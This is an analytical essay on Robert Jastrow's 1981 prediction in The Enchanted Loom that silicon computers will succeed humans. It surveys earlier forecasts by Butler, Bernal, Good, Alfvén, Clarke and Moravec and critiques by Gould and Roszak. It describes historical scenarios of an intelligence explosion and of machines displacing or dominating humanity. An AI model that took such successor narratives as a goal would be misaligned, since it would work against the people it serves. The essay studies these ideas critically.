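# Robert Jastrow's prediction of silicon successors in The Enchanted Loom (1981)

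## Who Robert Jastrow was, and who had predicted machine successors before him

*The Enchanted Loom: Mind in the Universe* is a popular science book by the American physicist Robert Jastrow, which Simon and Schuster published in November 1981. Most of it is a history of life and of the brain. At the end, Jastrow predicts that computers will soon match the human brain in power and compactness, and that life made of silicon will then succeed humans as the most intelligent life on Earth.

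### Jastrow and his book

Jastrow (1925–2008) was a New Yorker who received his doctorate from Columbia University in 1948 and became known for a short paper on nuclear forces. Experimenters had found that neutrons fired at protons sometimes bounced straight back, although the two particles attract each other and a neutron should pass with only a modest deflection. Jastrow proposed that the attractive force surrounds a hard repulsive core, and showed that this fit the data. By his own account, reprinted in NASA's *Dr. Robert Jastrow, 1925-2008* (2008), Robert Oppenheimer was sarcastic about the idea at a Princeton seminar but withdrew his criticisms after reading the paper. Physicists call the combined force law the Jastrow potential.

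Jastrow moved from nuclear physics to satellites in 1956, when he joined Vanguard, the first American satellite project, and worked on how the atmosphere affects orbits. When the Soviet Union accused the United States of keeping wreckage from Sputnik that had supposedly landed in Alaska, he went to a meeting in Moscow with calculations showing that it had come down over Asia. NASA hired him in 1958 to run its theoretical division. According to Arking's (2008) obituary, *Robert Jastrow*, he worried that science would not flourish inside a government centre, and in 1961 he set up the Goddard Institute for Space Studies next to Columbia, modelled on the Institute for Advanced Study. He directed it until he retired from NASA in 1981, the year the book was published. In 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a Washington think tank on science and public policy.

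The public knew Jastrow from television, where he appeared on more than a hundred CBS programmes about space. He also wrote about a dozen books and many magazine articles. He used computers in his work, and when Time printed his 1978 essay *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, its editors told readers that he used them daily and that they influenced his view of the future. But he was trained in neither computer science nor biology, and *The Enchanted Loom* depends heavily on both.

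Jastrow thought of *The Enchanted Loom* as the last book of a trilogy. The first, *Red Giants and White Dwarfs* (1967), was the bestseller. Mook found the second, *Until the Sun Dies* (1977), a weaker sequel in a 1978 review, *After the Big Bang*. Kirkus Reviews, in its 1981 review of *The Enchanted Loom*, described the three books as moving from astronomy to futurology, and from received wisdom to speculation to something "very iffy".

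The title comes from the British neuroscientist Charles Sherrington, who used the phrase in his Gifford Lectures of 1937–38. He pictured the cortex of a waking person as a dark sheet across which points of light spread until the brain becomes "an enchanted loom where millions of flashing shuttles weave a dissolving pattern". The image suits a book about brains and computers because the Jacquard loom, probably the machine Sherrington had in mind, used punched cards, as computers did for decades.

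### Three ideas that travel together

Forecasts of machine successors tend to combine three claims. The first is that machines are a *new species*, a kind of life that will outrank humans as humans outrank other animals. The second is *self-improvement*, meaning that machines will design better machines, so progress will no longer depend on human engineers. The third is *mind transfer*, copying a human mind into a computer, now usually called uploading.

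Each of these predictions could come true without the others. A machine species that people still had to design would advance only as fast as its designers did. Self-improving machines could surpass humanity whether or not anyone considered them alive. With mind transfer, some of the successors would remember having been human.

### From Butler to Moravec

Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* was less than four years old when Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, applied it to machinery. In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in The Press. Butler asked what creature would follow man in "the supremacy of the earth", and answered that people were building it themselves. His mechanism is a kind of breeding. People keep the machines that serve them well, and in this way human use does for machines what natural selection does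 for animals. In time machines would acquire a power of self-regulation that would be to them what intellect is to humans. Butler even noticed that machines often shrink as they improve, and gave the pocket watch as the descendant of the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century. (Miniaturization was to be Jastrow's main reason for thinking that computers would catch up with brains.)

Butler's machines need people to feed them, repair them and deliver their young. He expected them to treat humans roughly as humans treat horses and dogs, which he thought was quite well. He set no date beyond "the course of ages", and he ended by demanding the destruction of every machine on Earth. Commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin or criticise him, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machine evolution. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872),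 Butler added that machines already help make nearly every other machine, so industry as a whole reproduces even if no single machine can copy itself. People still do the designing, however. George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879) contains a darker version, in which machines with no consciousness maintain and reproduce themselves and replace humanity.

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined machine successors that developed from humans. He starts with a man whose body has failed. Surgeons keep the man's brain alive in a cylinder with an artificial blood supply and wire its nerves to instruments. Brains that can send signals to machines can also send them to one another, so the next stage is a compound mind, whose older members pass on their memories before they die. Finally, synthetic parts replace the brain cells, which Bernal thought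 need not interrupt consciousness. He argued that such beings would increasingly feel the advantage of having no organic matter in them when living in space.

Bernal gave no date, but he thought there was "about an even chance" that something like this would happen. He suggested that perhaps a tenth of the population, scientists and people who thought like them, would transform themselves and leave for space. The rest would keep the Earth as a "human zoo", so well run that its inhabitants would not know they were under observation. Electronic computers did not exist in 1929, so Bernal did not describe copying a mind into one. But he already assumed, as later accounts of gradual uploading do, that a person survives if the parts change one at a time.

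The British statistician I. J. Good added self-improvement to predictions of machine successors. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, in a passage that Vinge (1993) quotes in *Technological Singularity*.

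Good's argument shows that the machine could improve on human designs, but not that each improvement would make the next one as easy. If improvements become harder to find faster than the designers become cleverer, the intelligence explosion peters out. Good believed that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. He was not predicting a successor species in Butler's sense.

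The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, who won a Nobel Prize in 1970, told the story as satire. *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966), which he published under the name Olof Johannesson, is written as a history from a distant future in which computers run everything. Its narrator explains that nature first tried to make computers directly from minerals, but this proved too hard, so it made living things as an intermediate step. The narrator describes nerves as a first attempt at wiring and says mammals beat the dinosaurs because their nervous systems were closer to true computers. In this account, man is great because he alone among the animals was clever enough to see that "the purpose of evolution was the computer".

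Alfvén also called the partnership of humans and computers the "symbiotic age". People build and tend the machines, which solve human problems, at first by giving advice and later by giving something close to orders. The narrator writes as this age is ending and an age of complete computer domination is about to begin. Alfvén gave no dates. The narrator concedes that the evolutionary part of the account is a traditional, mystical way of looking at things, whereas Jastrow would offer a similar reading of the fossil record seriously.

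Fred Hoyle, the British astronomer, gave a sober version of the same natural history at about the same time. In *Man in the Universe*, he describes animal evolution as chemistry gradually giving way to electronics. Plants need only chemistry. Animals move, so they also need a guidance system, and both hunting and being hunted favor better guidance. The brain at first serves the body, but eventually the body exists mainly to supply the brain. Hoyle found it somewhat ironic to ask whether computers can think, since the people asking are themselves computers, though far more complicated than any yet built. He did not predict machine successors in this passage, but a reader who accepts that brains are electronic devices has little reason to think that the evolved ones must be the last.

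In 1968 Playboy published Arthur C. Clarke's essay *The Mind of the Machine*, which took the intelligence explosion from Good and a related point from Marvin Minsky of MIT, who thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. Clarke expected machines to improve themselves over a few computer generations, each perhaps only months long. Afterward humans, "no longer the dominant species", might be few, possibly a million, and mostly nomadic, while ultraintelligent machines pursued their own affairs in the deep sea and in orbit. He compared these humans to the Amish, who prosper inside a larger society whose values they largely reject. This arrangement might last for centuries, until the "mechanical offspring" perhaps left for the stars. Clarke was vague about when this would start, but he was sure that well before the late twenty-first century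 even superior people would be unable to sell their abilities.

The mathematician John Kemeny, one of the creators of Dartmouth College's time-sharing system, was more cautious. In *Man and the Computer* (1972), he asks whether computers qualify as a species. Edgar Canty's review in Creative Computing, *Man and the Computer* (1976), lists the traits Kemeny found in them: metabolism, locomotion, reproduction, individuality, intelligence and naturalness. Kemeny then asks whether the new species is a symbiote or a parasite, and leaves the answer to human foresight. Looking ahead to 1990, he describes computers in business, schools and homes, with people and machines evolving together to human benefit and neither replacing the other.

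Others in the 1970s were much less gentle. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a long study of possible extraterrestrial life, quotes James Wesley's view that machines are a form of life competing with the carbon-based kind and "will make carbon-based life extinct". Freitas also cites the Sussex psychologist N. S. Sutherland, who expected computers to improve themselves by building on the experience of earlier computers.

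Hans Moravec, who was working on computer vision at Stanford, put all three ideas into one essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978). He began with the problem that his machines were far too slow. To estimate how much faster they needed to be, he treated the signal in the optic nerve, which has a million fibres, as an image of a million pixels. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation on such an image, so he reasoned that it performs about a thousand operations per image. The eye handles about ten images a second, which gives 10,000 operations a second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec acknowledged that he was assuming the cortex computes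 as intensively as the retina.

He thought electronics could close the gap in ten years. If software kept pace, machines as intelligent as people would appear in the late 1980s for the price of a fairly large computer, and fifteen years later for the price of a pocket calculator. They would then engineer their own hardware and software. Machine societies would expand through space faster than human ones, the ratio of people to machines would approach zero, and a descendant "of our culture, but not our genes" would inherit the universe.

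For people who wanted to join their machine successors, Moravec described an operation, a version of Bernal's gradual replacement in which the mind ends up in a computer. A surgeon, probably a machine, opens the skull of a conscious patient and examines a clump of about a hundred neurons. The surgeon writes a program that simulates the clump and wires it into the surrounding brain. The patient presses a button to switch between the neurons and the simulation until satisfied that they are no different. Then the surgeon removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. At the end the whole mind is running on the computer, and its owner can speed it up, store spare copies or radio it to the Moon.

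### How much was left for Jastrow

Very little of Jastrow's prediction was new. Butler had written about a new species of machines in his letter to The Press, 118 years before *The Enchanted Loom*. Good's paper had described machines that improve themselves, and the idea had appeared in Playboy in 1968. Alfvén and Kemeny had both written about symbiosis between people and computers. Mind transfer was the least familiar of these ideas, but Moravec had already worked it out in more detail than a general reader would need, in an essay that Jastrow may not have seen. A palaeontologist who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in April 1982 observed that the part about computers took up fewer than thirty pages and that others had said it before, if less eloquently.

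Jastrow had a different kind of audience and authority. Butler and Alfvén both wrote under pseudonyms, Butler in a colonial newspaper. Jastrow was the director of a NASA institute when he told readers of Time that the next intelligent species was more likely to be "made of silicon" than of flesh and blood.

Jastrow also differed from Moravec in what he took evolution to prove. Moravec's essay also opens with the history of life, but he used it to argue that intelligence cannot be very hard to construct. He reasoned that octopuses and vertebrates evolved it separately, from a common ancestor with only a primitive nerve net, so engineers could reasonably hope to build it too. Jastrow's argument, unlike Moravec's, depends on an upward trend. He read the fossil record as a long climb towards greater intelligence, and expected a successor to humanity because he saw no reason for the climb to stop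 with human beings.

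## What Jastrow argued and the dates he gave, 1978 to 1981

Jastrow published his forecast twice in 1978, in the Time essay and in a Penthouse interview with Richard Ballad, and gave growth rates and dates in both. Afflictor's blog post *I Say That Computers, As We Call Them, Are A Newly Emerging* reprints parts of the interview. In the book three years later, he added mind transfer, which does not appear in the Time essay.

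*The Enchanted Loom* has twelve chapters. The first four run from the origin of life to what Jastrow called the smell brain and the vision brain. The next two, "Brains and Computers" and "Circuits in the Brain", cover circuitry, so the book presents the brain as electronics well before it reaches the human brain. "A Guiding Hand" and "The Final Step" follow. The last four chapters, whose titles suggest the book's argument, are "The Old Brain and the New", "Our Brain's Successor", "The Thinking Computer" and "An End and a Beginning".

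### The argument step by step

1. **The history of life shows a trend towards intelligence** (the book, and briefly Time). The New York Review of Books quotes Jastrow on a "seemingly inexorable trend toward greater intelligence in the higher animals", from which he inferred that humans are not the last word. In Time he wrote that a new species would surpass humans as humans had surpassed *Homo erectus*.
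2. **The human brain has stopped growing** (Time). Its gross size has not changed in 100,000 years. Jastrow allowed that its organisation may have improved, but a skull of fixed size can hold only so much wiring.
3. **Intelligence comes from the number and connection of circuits** (the book). A machine with enough circuits in a small enough space will therefore match the brain.
4. **Computer power grows exponentially** (Time and Penthouse). It increases tenfold every seven or eight years, with "no natural limit in sight".
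5. **So the successor will be silicon** (all three). In Time, Jastrow wrote that only a "carbon-chemistry chauvinist" would expect it to be flesh and blood.

The silicon successors Jastrow predicted were computers, although his remark to Penthouse that silicon is chemically similar to carbon could suggest organisms with a silicon biochemistry. He liked silicon because it resists damage and because a brain made of it could be as large as anyone wanted.

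Jastrow's prediction that computers would overtake the brain assumes only that the brain stays the same, computers keep growing, and intelligence is a matter of circuits. A reader could reject the evolutionary trend, as the palaeontologist in The New York Review of Books did, and still expect machines to catch up. Jastrow needed the trend for his bigger claim that the overtaking machine would be humanity's successor and that humanity was "destined" to have one.

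An upward trend is a safe guide to the future only if something keeps driving it, and Jastrow took no firm position on what that was. In the book he wondered whether a history with such a clear direction could really be undirected. He discussed the same question in *Scientist Caught Between Two Faiths*, a 1982 interview in Christianity Today, and called himself an agnostic. Every event in that history looked to him like blind chance, but he found it hard to believe that chance explained everything, and he thought science could not settle the question.

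Jastrow's point about the skull is weaker than it looks, because people went from stone tools to integrated circuits during those same 100,000 years with brains of the same size. Language, writing, or the number of people may have made the difference, but extra brain tissue did not, so a species can become more capable without a larger skull. In Time, Jastrow added that the brain has what he called a wiring defect. He said it freezes when it has to take in several streams of information at once and act on them quickly, because it evolved when life was slower. This is a better reason to expect machines to outperform people at some tasks, such as making fast decisions in a crisis, but it does not show that they will do so at every task.

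Jastrow's argument depends mostly on his claim about circuits. Many people in 1981 disagreed with it, thinking that more circuits would only ever make a computer a bigger calculator. According to The New York Review of Books' summary, Jastrow replied that size had kept computers from matching brains, and that chips were removing this obstacle. A computer made of vacuum tubes would have had to be several times larger than New York to match even an australopithecine, an early relative of humans with a much smaller brain.

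But a machine with as many circuits as a brain still needs the right connections or the right program, and no one can find those by counting components. Moravec had at least made it a condition that software keep pace. Jastrow came closest to an answer when he remarked in Time that the best computers of 1978 could already learn by experience. If a machine can learn, its makers don't have to work out every connection themselves. Jastrow's only worked example was a program that played checkers.

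### Programmed drives and Samuel's checkers program

Jastrow used the checkers program to answer a different objection, that a computer cannot be alive because it has no drives or emotions. He argued that nature programmed drives into our ancestors to help them survive, and that engineers can program useful ones into machines. Arthur Samuel, he wrote, taught two IBM computers to play checkers and had them practise against each other. They learned slowly until Samuel "programmed in the will to win" by making a computer look more moves ahead whenever it was losing. After that they learned very quickly. One of them beat Samuel, and later beat a champion who had not lost to a human in eight years.

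As Jastrow described it, Samuel added a rule about how far to search. The rule has the same effect as a motive in a person, since someone who hates losing also concentrates harder when behind, but it does not require the machine to mind losing. Whether this counts against Jastrow depends on what he meant by a drive, and he seems to have cared about the effect. He used similar criteria for life, telling Penthouse that computers are alive because they react to stimuli, think, reason and learn by experience. He did not think it mattered that they do not feed or reproduce by themselves, because people supply the electricity and build the next machine.

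Jastrow did not expect silicon life to have human emotions. In Afflictor's extracts, he said those emotions come from traits that helped our ancestors survive on the African savannah. He thought silicon beings might have other emotions, or take pleasure in something like music and in the order of the universe, and that curiosity might drive them. This is guesswork, as he more or less admitted when he said he did not know what their "kicks" would be.

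### A newer brain on top of the old one

In the book Jastrow drew a second prediction from the history of the brain, and it leads somewhere rather different from the five steps.

Jastrow's account starts with the first fishes, whose brains had three compartments: one for smell, one for vision, and one for balance and coordination. Reptiles inherited this plan. Between their smell and vision compartments lay the diencephalon, which compared signals from the senses and selected an action. It also held the instincts for sex, food, and fight or flight. Mammals kept these instincts and added new ones, above all the care of helpless young, whereas reptile parents, Jastrow noted, were liable to eat theirs.

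Early mammals were nocturnal for about 100 million years, and in that time their smell brain expanded. It had two swellings, the cerebral hemispheres. When the dinosaurs disappeared and mammals began to move about by day, they needed more circuits to analyse what they saw, and those circuits went into the hemispheres too. The cortex, the outer layer of the hemispheres, kept growing until in humans it enveloped the old brain. Jastrow thought the result was "as if two mentalities resided in the same body", one running ancient programs for survival and the other ruled by reason, with the cortex usually but not always in control. As evidence of the two mentalities, he cited experiments in which a tiny electrical stimulus to the hypothalamus, a part of the old brain, produced anger, fear or hunger.

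Just as the new brain had grown on top of the old, he wrote, "a still newer and greater brain" would join the cortex and work with it. The combined creature would be as far above humans as humans are above the forest mammals of the dinosaur age.

This is the triune brain, a theory that the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed in the 1960s and Carl Sagan popularised in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977). Kirkus Reviews complained in 1981 that Sagan and Jastrow had both revived a nineteenth-century psychology in which a superior reasoning faculty struggles with the beast within. Neuroscientists who study how brains evolved now reject the theory, which survives mainly in popular psychology. Fishes, reptiles and mammals all have the same main divisions of the brain. Reptiles have a counterpart of the cortex that develops from the same region of the embryo, and fishes have a hypothalamus.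 Mammals therefore enlarged and reorganised parts that vertebrates already had, rather than adding a new brain to a reptile's, and the supposedly old parts went on evolving as well. The cortex also takes part in both emotion and reason, so the two can't be divided between old and new parts of the brain.

If evolution never stacked one brain on another, Jastrow had no precedent for a third layer and loses his reason for thinking that the computer would join the human brain. His prediction of a crossover is little affected, because it depends on circuits and growth rates.

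The analogy has a problem even if MacLean was right. The reptile brain and the cortex share a skull, a blood supply and genes, and they die together, but a computer has its own power supply and can keep running after its user dies. The analogy is also unflattering to humans. If the computer is to the cortex what the cortex is to the old brain, human reason would persist in the new creature as a source of impulses that something cleverer usually overrules.

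### Growth rates, dates and the implied gap

Jastrow gave these dates in the two magazines:

| | Time essay (1978) | Penthouse interview (1978) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of computer power | Tenfold every eight years since 1946 | Tenfold every seven years since 1950 |
| Computers as a form of life | "Emergent" in about 15 years, so about 1993 | Already "newly emerging" |
| Crossover date | Begins in the 1990s | By the end of the twentieth century |
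| Partnership with humans | Under way by the 1990s; "will not last very long" | Computers regulate twenty-first-century society; a symbiosis may follow |
| New species fully evolved | About a million years | No date |

In the book, as The New York Review of Books summarises it, computers would reach human capacity at human size "soon".

Jastrow's two growth rates give the same total increase by 1978. Tenfold growth every eight years from 1946 makes four tenfold steps, or a factor of 10,000, and so does tenfold growth every seven years from 1950. He apparently had one total in mind and counted from different starting years. The first rate is a doubling every 29 months, and the second is a doubling every 25 months.

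Four steps also fit his four computer generations, which were vacuum tubes, transistors, simple integrated circuits and the "miracle chips" of 1978. Each generation lasted about eight years and increased computing power about tenfold. He expected a fifth in the 1980s, built from bubble memories (which store data as tiny magnetised spots in a thin film) and Josephson junctions (very fast superconducting switches). He expected the sixth to arrive in the 1990s and begin to match the brain in compactness and reasoning power.

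Jastrow gave no figure for the power of the brain in the Time essay, but his dates imply one. The sixth generation was two generations away, and a tenfold gain in each makes a factor of a hundred. Counting in years gives a similar answer. In the 17 years from 1978 to the middle of the 1990s, computer power would grow by a factor of 10^(17/8), or about 130, at the Time rate and 10^(17/7), or about 270, at the Penthouse rate. The earliest and latest dates he allowed widen the range to between about 30 (the Time rate, to 1990) and about 1,400 (the Penthouse rate, to 2000). So he must have placed the brain only about two powers of ten above the computers of 1978, or three at most.

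This gap is surprisingly small. Moravec, writing in the same years, estimated that human vision alone required 1.6 million times the computing power of a PDP-10. Part of the difference between the two estimates may come from the choice of computer, since the best supercomputers of 1978 were perhaps a hundred times as fast as a PDP-10. Even starting from one of those supercomputers, computing power would have to grow more than 10,000-fold, which would take about thirty years at Jastrow's rates. Starting from the PDP-10, it would take 43 to 50 years.

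Yet Moravec's dates were, if anything, slightly earlier than Jastrow's. He thought electronics could close his much larger gap in ten years, which would require computing power to grow tenfold about every nineteen months. Moravec assumed a huge gap and very fast growth, while Jastrow assumed a small gap and moderate growth. Because these assumptions contradict each other, the similarity of their dates is poor evidence for either forecast.

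Jastrow told Penthouse that by 2000 these machines would resemble "a freshly minted Ph.D.", with great reasoning strength in a narrow field and no human wisdom. They would work alongside managers, who would provide the intuition. His crossover was therefore a match in reasoning power and compactness, but not in every human ability.

The figure of a million years is harder to reconcile with his other dates. Jastrow took it from the history of life, in which new human species had needed about that long to appear. But he expected a silicon successor because computers evolve much faster than that. If their power grows tenfold every eight years, it goes through twelve such steps in a century. He may have meant that computers would match people in the 1990s, but that anything deserving to be called a new species would take far longer to mature. If so, the partnership that "will not last very long"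 could still last many thousands of years.

### The scientist who enters the computer

*The Enchanted Loom* ends with mind transfer, on pages 166 and 167. In the passage, as quoted in Roszak's *From Satori to Silicon Valley* (2000), Jastrow imagines that "a bold scientist" will one day tap the contents of his mind and transfer them into a computer. Jastrow reasons that because "mind is the essence of being", the scientist would then live in the computer, with the machine as his body. He supposes that intelligence anywhere in the cosmos takes this form once it matures, housed in "indestructible lattices of silicon" that would free it from ageing and death.

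With the word "because", Jastrow inferred the scientist's survival directly from the transfer of the mind's contents. But even if the transfer works and the computer now holds everything that was in the scientist's mind, the scientist may still be sitting in the chair, with the same memories and the same prospect of dying. Someone who believes that a person is a pattern of mental contents can say that one person now has two continuations, while someone who believes that a person is a particular living brain will say that the scientist has made a very good copy and gained nothing. Moravec's gradual operation, by contrast, avoids leaving an original behind.

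"Indestructible" is also too strong, because in the Time essay human partners keep the computer going with electricity and spare parts. Silicon minds can live forever only if someone can copy them to new hardware when the old hardware fails.

Jastrow believed that other civilisations had already made the change. He argued in the book that life must have started quickly on Earth, because bacteria existed when the planet was only a billion years old. Life was therefore probably not hard to start, and if so, it should be common. He wrote in Time that most planets are billions of years older than the Earth, and that any life on them must have passed through the stage humans are about to enter long ago. Our television signals had already passed about fifty stars like the sun, and he expected a reply within 15 or 20 years, perhaps from something like R2-D2, the robot in *Star Wars*. An early start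 on one planet is weak evidence for these claims. In 1982 he told Christianity Today that the idea of beings more advanced than humans was only a suggestion, "admittedly without any proof".

Jastrow gave three answers to what becomes of humans. The first is replacement. When Penthouse asked him whether computers would triumph, he said yes, as mammals triumphed over the dinosaurs. The second is partnership. In the Time essay he borrowed Kemeny's idea of symbiosis and called it temporary, but in the interview he said that people might go on serving the silicon brain while it served them. According to Kirkus Reviews, humans and machines in the book jointly seek contact with older civilisations that have achieved the same union. The third is mind transfer, in which the successors are human, or at least remember being human.

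The partnership, the bold scientist and independent silicon life could be successive stages of a single history, but Jastrow's descriptions of the successor are inconsistent. He told Penthouse that silicon life would have none of our emotions, whereas a scientist who moved his whole mind into a computer would bring his emotions along, including those Jastrow traced to the reptile and the old mammal.

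Jastrow's account of how the partnership ends also has a gap. In the Time essay, man builds every new computer, "as he does today", and Jastrow did not suggest there that machines would take over the job. A silicon species that outlived its human partners would therefore have no way to reproduce without something like Good's ultraintelligent machine, which designs its own successors.

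## How critics and later writers responded

The reviewers of *The Enchanted Loom* objected less to Jastrow's predictions about computers than to his account of evolution. The longest review appeared in The New York Review of Books on 15 April 1982. It was almost certainly by Stephen Jay Gould, the Harvard palaeontologist, who spent much of his career arguing that evolution is not a story of progress. He thought the part about computers was "conceivably correct in outline", but wrote that the rest "fails badly" as an essay in evolutionary history.

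### Gould and the ladder of progress

Gould argued that even if life had climbed steadily towards intelligence, we could infer nothing from this about machines. Living things change through descent, copying errors and natural selection, but "computers do not breed." There is therefore no reason to expect any direction this process gives to life to carry over into industry.

A defender of Jastrow could borrow Butler's answer that people breed machines by keeping the useful ones. But then buyers' preferences would determine how machines develop, and fossils are no evidence of those preferences. The vocabulary of computing may have made it easier to confuse technical change with biological evolution. Jastrow counted computers in "generations", as other people do, and Roszak later noticed that this treats each machine as the child of the one before.

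Gould also denied that evolution had tended toward greater intelligence. Most multicellular creatures are insects, which have flourished for a very long time without becoming more intelligent, and each human gut holds more *E. coli* than there are people on Earth. For five-sixths of its history, life consisted of bacteria and blue-green algae that changed little in appearance. Jastrow called this "some three billion years of invisible progress", which assumes a trend that nobody can see. Gould pictured evolution as a bush with millions of branches. The branches that led to aardvarks and artichokes are as long as the one that led to us, though we are naturally curious about our own. Even our branch owed a lot to accident. Gould suggested that if the primates had died out in the Cretaceous extinction, horses might now be treating good legs as the universal measure of progress.

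Jastrow wrote that the monkey had hardly changed in 30 million years, and that "His story was complete", while the ape went on evolving. Gould replied that "the monkey" is more than a hundred species, from marmosets to baboons, and that monkeys are the most successful primates, whereas only about five species of apes remain. The small talapoin monkey has a bigger brain relative to its body than any ape.

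Jastrow and Gould also disagreed about body size. In Jastrow's account, the largest animals in each generation are the safest from attack and leave the most offspring, so a lineage keeps growing larger until it runs short of food. Biologists call this tendency Cope's rule. Gould objected that it has no accepted explanation and is far from inevitable. In the most careful study he knew, of Mesozoic clams, one lineage in six grew larger and the rest stayed the same. He favoured the idea that size changes at random. If a group's founders are small, their descendants have more room to become larger than smaller, so the average size rises even though nothing favours large animals. The same reasoning would apply to intelligence, which started at zero and could only increase.

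The clams are an awkward example for Gould, though. One in six grew and none shrank, which is a trend, if a weak one. A random process should have made some of them smaller, unless they were already about as small as clams can be.

Gould also found plain errors, such as Jastrow's claim that Byron and Cromwell had five-pound brains. Kirkus Reviews had already complained that the book presented as fact many points that specialists were still debating in their journals, and that it described Hubel and Wiesel's work on vision, which had just won a Nobel Prize, unclearly. Its reviewer admired Jastrow's gift for condensing a subject but wished for "more facts and less fancy".

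Gould suspected that Jastrow read the fossils so differently from paleontologists because he had "a theological bottom line". Jastrow and a few other astronomers had already treated the big bang as the scientific version of Genesis. The suspicion may be fair, but a religious motive would not make the trend false. Gould made a better argument in a footnote. Jastrow had asked whether humans could have come from the dust "by chance alone", but Darwin never said that they did. Mutations arise by chance, and natural selection keeps the useful ones. Monkeys typing at random will never produce the *Aeneid* if they start afresh each time, but they will if they keep every letter that lands in the right place.

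If evolution is not a ladder leading to intelligence, Jastrow can no longer call silicon life our "destined" successor, but computers could still overtake the human brain as he predicted. He also loses most of his support for the existence of older civilisations, because an ancient planet may have only bacteria. Gould agreed with him about the importance of circuits. He thought that wit and insight might need only a vast increase in the number and connections of circuits, and he pointed out that water at 50 degrees is not half boiling. A bigger computer might likewise do something new instead of just keeping accounts faster.

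Gould preferred to call the arrival of machine intelligence a true discontinuity in the Earth's history. He was following the MIT historian Bruce Mazlish, who in 1967 had suggested adding computers to Freud's list of blows to human pride. Copernicus moved us from the centre of the universe, Darwin classed us as animals and Freud denied our rationality. Computers would end the belief that our mental power is unique. Gould's version is no more comforting than Jastrow's, since he described silicon chips as "the agents of our future irrelevance".

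### What later biology adds

Biologists have since found stronger evidence for evolutionary trends than Gould allowed. In *Cope's Rule in the Evolution of Marine Animals*, Noel Heim and colleagues (2015) compared the sizes of more than 17,000 genera and found that average body volume had increased about 150-fold over 542 million years. Random drift away from small ancestors could not explain so large an increase. Most of it occurred because groups of larger animals split into more new genera than other groups did. This differs from Jastrow's trend, in which the biggest individuals outcompete the rest in every generation.

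Later research complicates Jastrow's account, in which mammals added brain circuits as soon as they came out into the daylight. In *Brawn before Brains in Placental Mammals after the End-Cretaceous Extinction* (2022), Ornella Bertrand and colleagues found that mammals' brains became smaller relative to their bodies after the dinosaurs disappeared, because their bodies grew faster than their brains. Relative brain size rose only later, separately in several groups.

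The best reply to Gould is probably that intelligence evolved separately in several groups. Crows and apes both make tools, although their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago, and Moravec had made a similar point about octopuses. If intelligence keeps evolving, it is not an accident of one lineage. This doesn't show how often intelligence leads to anything like a computer, which has happened only once on Earth.

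In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligent life is very rare. Humans appeared after most of the Earth's habitable period had passed. The lifetime of a star and the pace of evolution are unrelated, so it would be odd if they happened to match. Carter proposed that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a star's lifetime allows, because it requires several very improbable "hard steps". It would therefore evolve on only a few planets, and usually late in their habitable periods.

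Daniel Mills and colleagues (2025), in *A Reassessment of the "Hard-Steps" Model for the Evolution of Intelligent Life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. They propose that each stage followed fairly readily once the right conditions existed, such as enough oxygen in the air. A step that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lines dying out or the first one crowding out its rivals. If they are right, Jastrow's older civilisations become more plausible again. Their account still would not support a steady climb, because the next stage might not be possible until the air changed, which may take a billion years.

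### Leaving the body behind

Theodore Roszak, a historian and critic of computer culture, was interested in Jastrow's bold scientist who moves his mind into a machine. He credited Jastrow with being among the first to predict disembodied intelligence, which is generous, since Bernal and Moravec had made similar predictions earlier. He also accused Jastrow of "high tech Manicheanism", after the ancient religion that set a good spirit against evil matter. Roszak traced the wish to leave the body back to Pythagoras and Plato, who found in mathematics something that does not die, and to Descartes, who separated the calculating mind from the body. The computer, a machine for calculation, became the new object of this wish, and Roszak thought it appealed to people because "Machines do not die."

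This is a plausible account of why people like the idea, and Jastrow did write of liberation from "the weakness of the mortal flesh". But people also want cures for cancer because they are afraid of dying, and that doesn't count against the cures. Roszak's more serious charge concerns an inference he found in Jastrow, that because a person is their thinking brain, the person survives if a computer simulates that brain.

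Moravec (1986) gave the fullest defence of this inference in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. He called the view that a person is a particular piece of living matter "body identity". Against it he defended "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and that the rest is "mere jelly".

Moravec tested the two views by imagining a machine that scans a traveller, takes the body apart and builds a duplicate elsewhere from local atoms. Anyone who believes in body identity must regard the machine as an execution device. Moravec thought the traveller arrives, and arrives twice if two receivers pick up the signal. He compared the traveller to the sentence "I am not jelly", which remains one message even when printed in thousands of books and survives as long as a copy exists or someone remembers it.

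Unlike a sentence, a person keeps changing, so Moravec added that two copies start as one person and become two as their experiences diverge. On this view, killing one copy at the instant of arrival destroys nobody, but killing one a year later is murder. A recent backup would save most of a person who died.

This raises a logical problem about identity. If the traveller is the same person as each of the two arrivals, the arrivals must be the same person as each other, and a year later they plainly are not. "Most of you" is also a strange way to describe survival, which people usually take to be all or nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a solution to both problems in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has memories, intentions and a character that continue yours, even if that person is not identical to you. This can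 be true to a degree, and it can be true of two people at once. Jastrow's scientist could then agree that the computer is not strictly him and still have nearly everything he wanted.

The case for mind transfer is strongest in this form, though whoever is left in the chair may find it poor consolation.

Moravec's gradual operation doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. The patient could still die even if nobody can name the clump of neurons at which it happened, just as day becomes night though nobody can name the minute it does.

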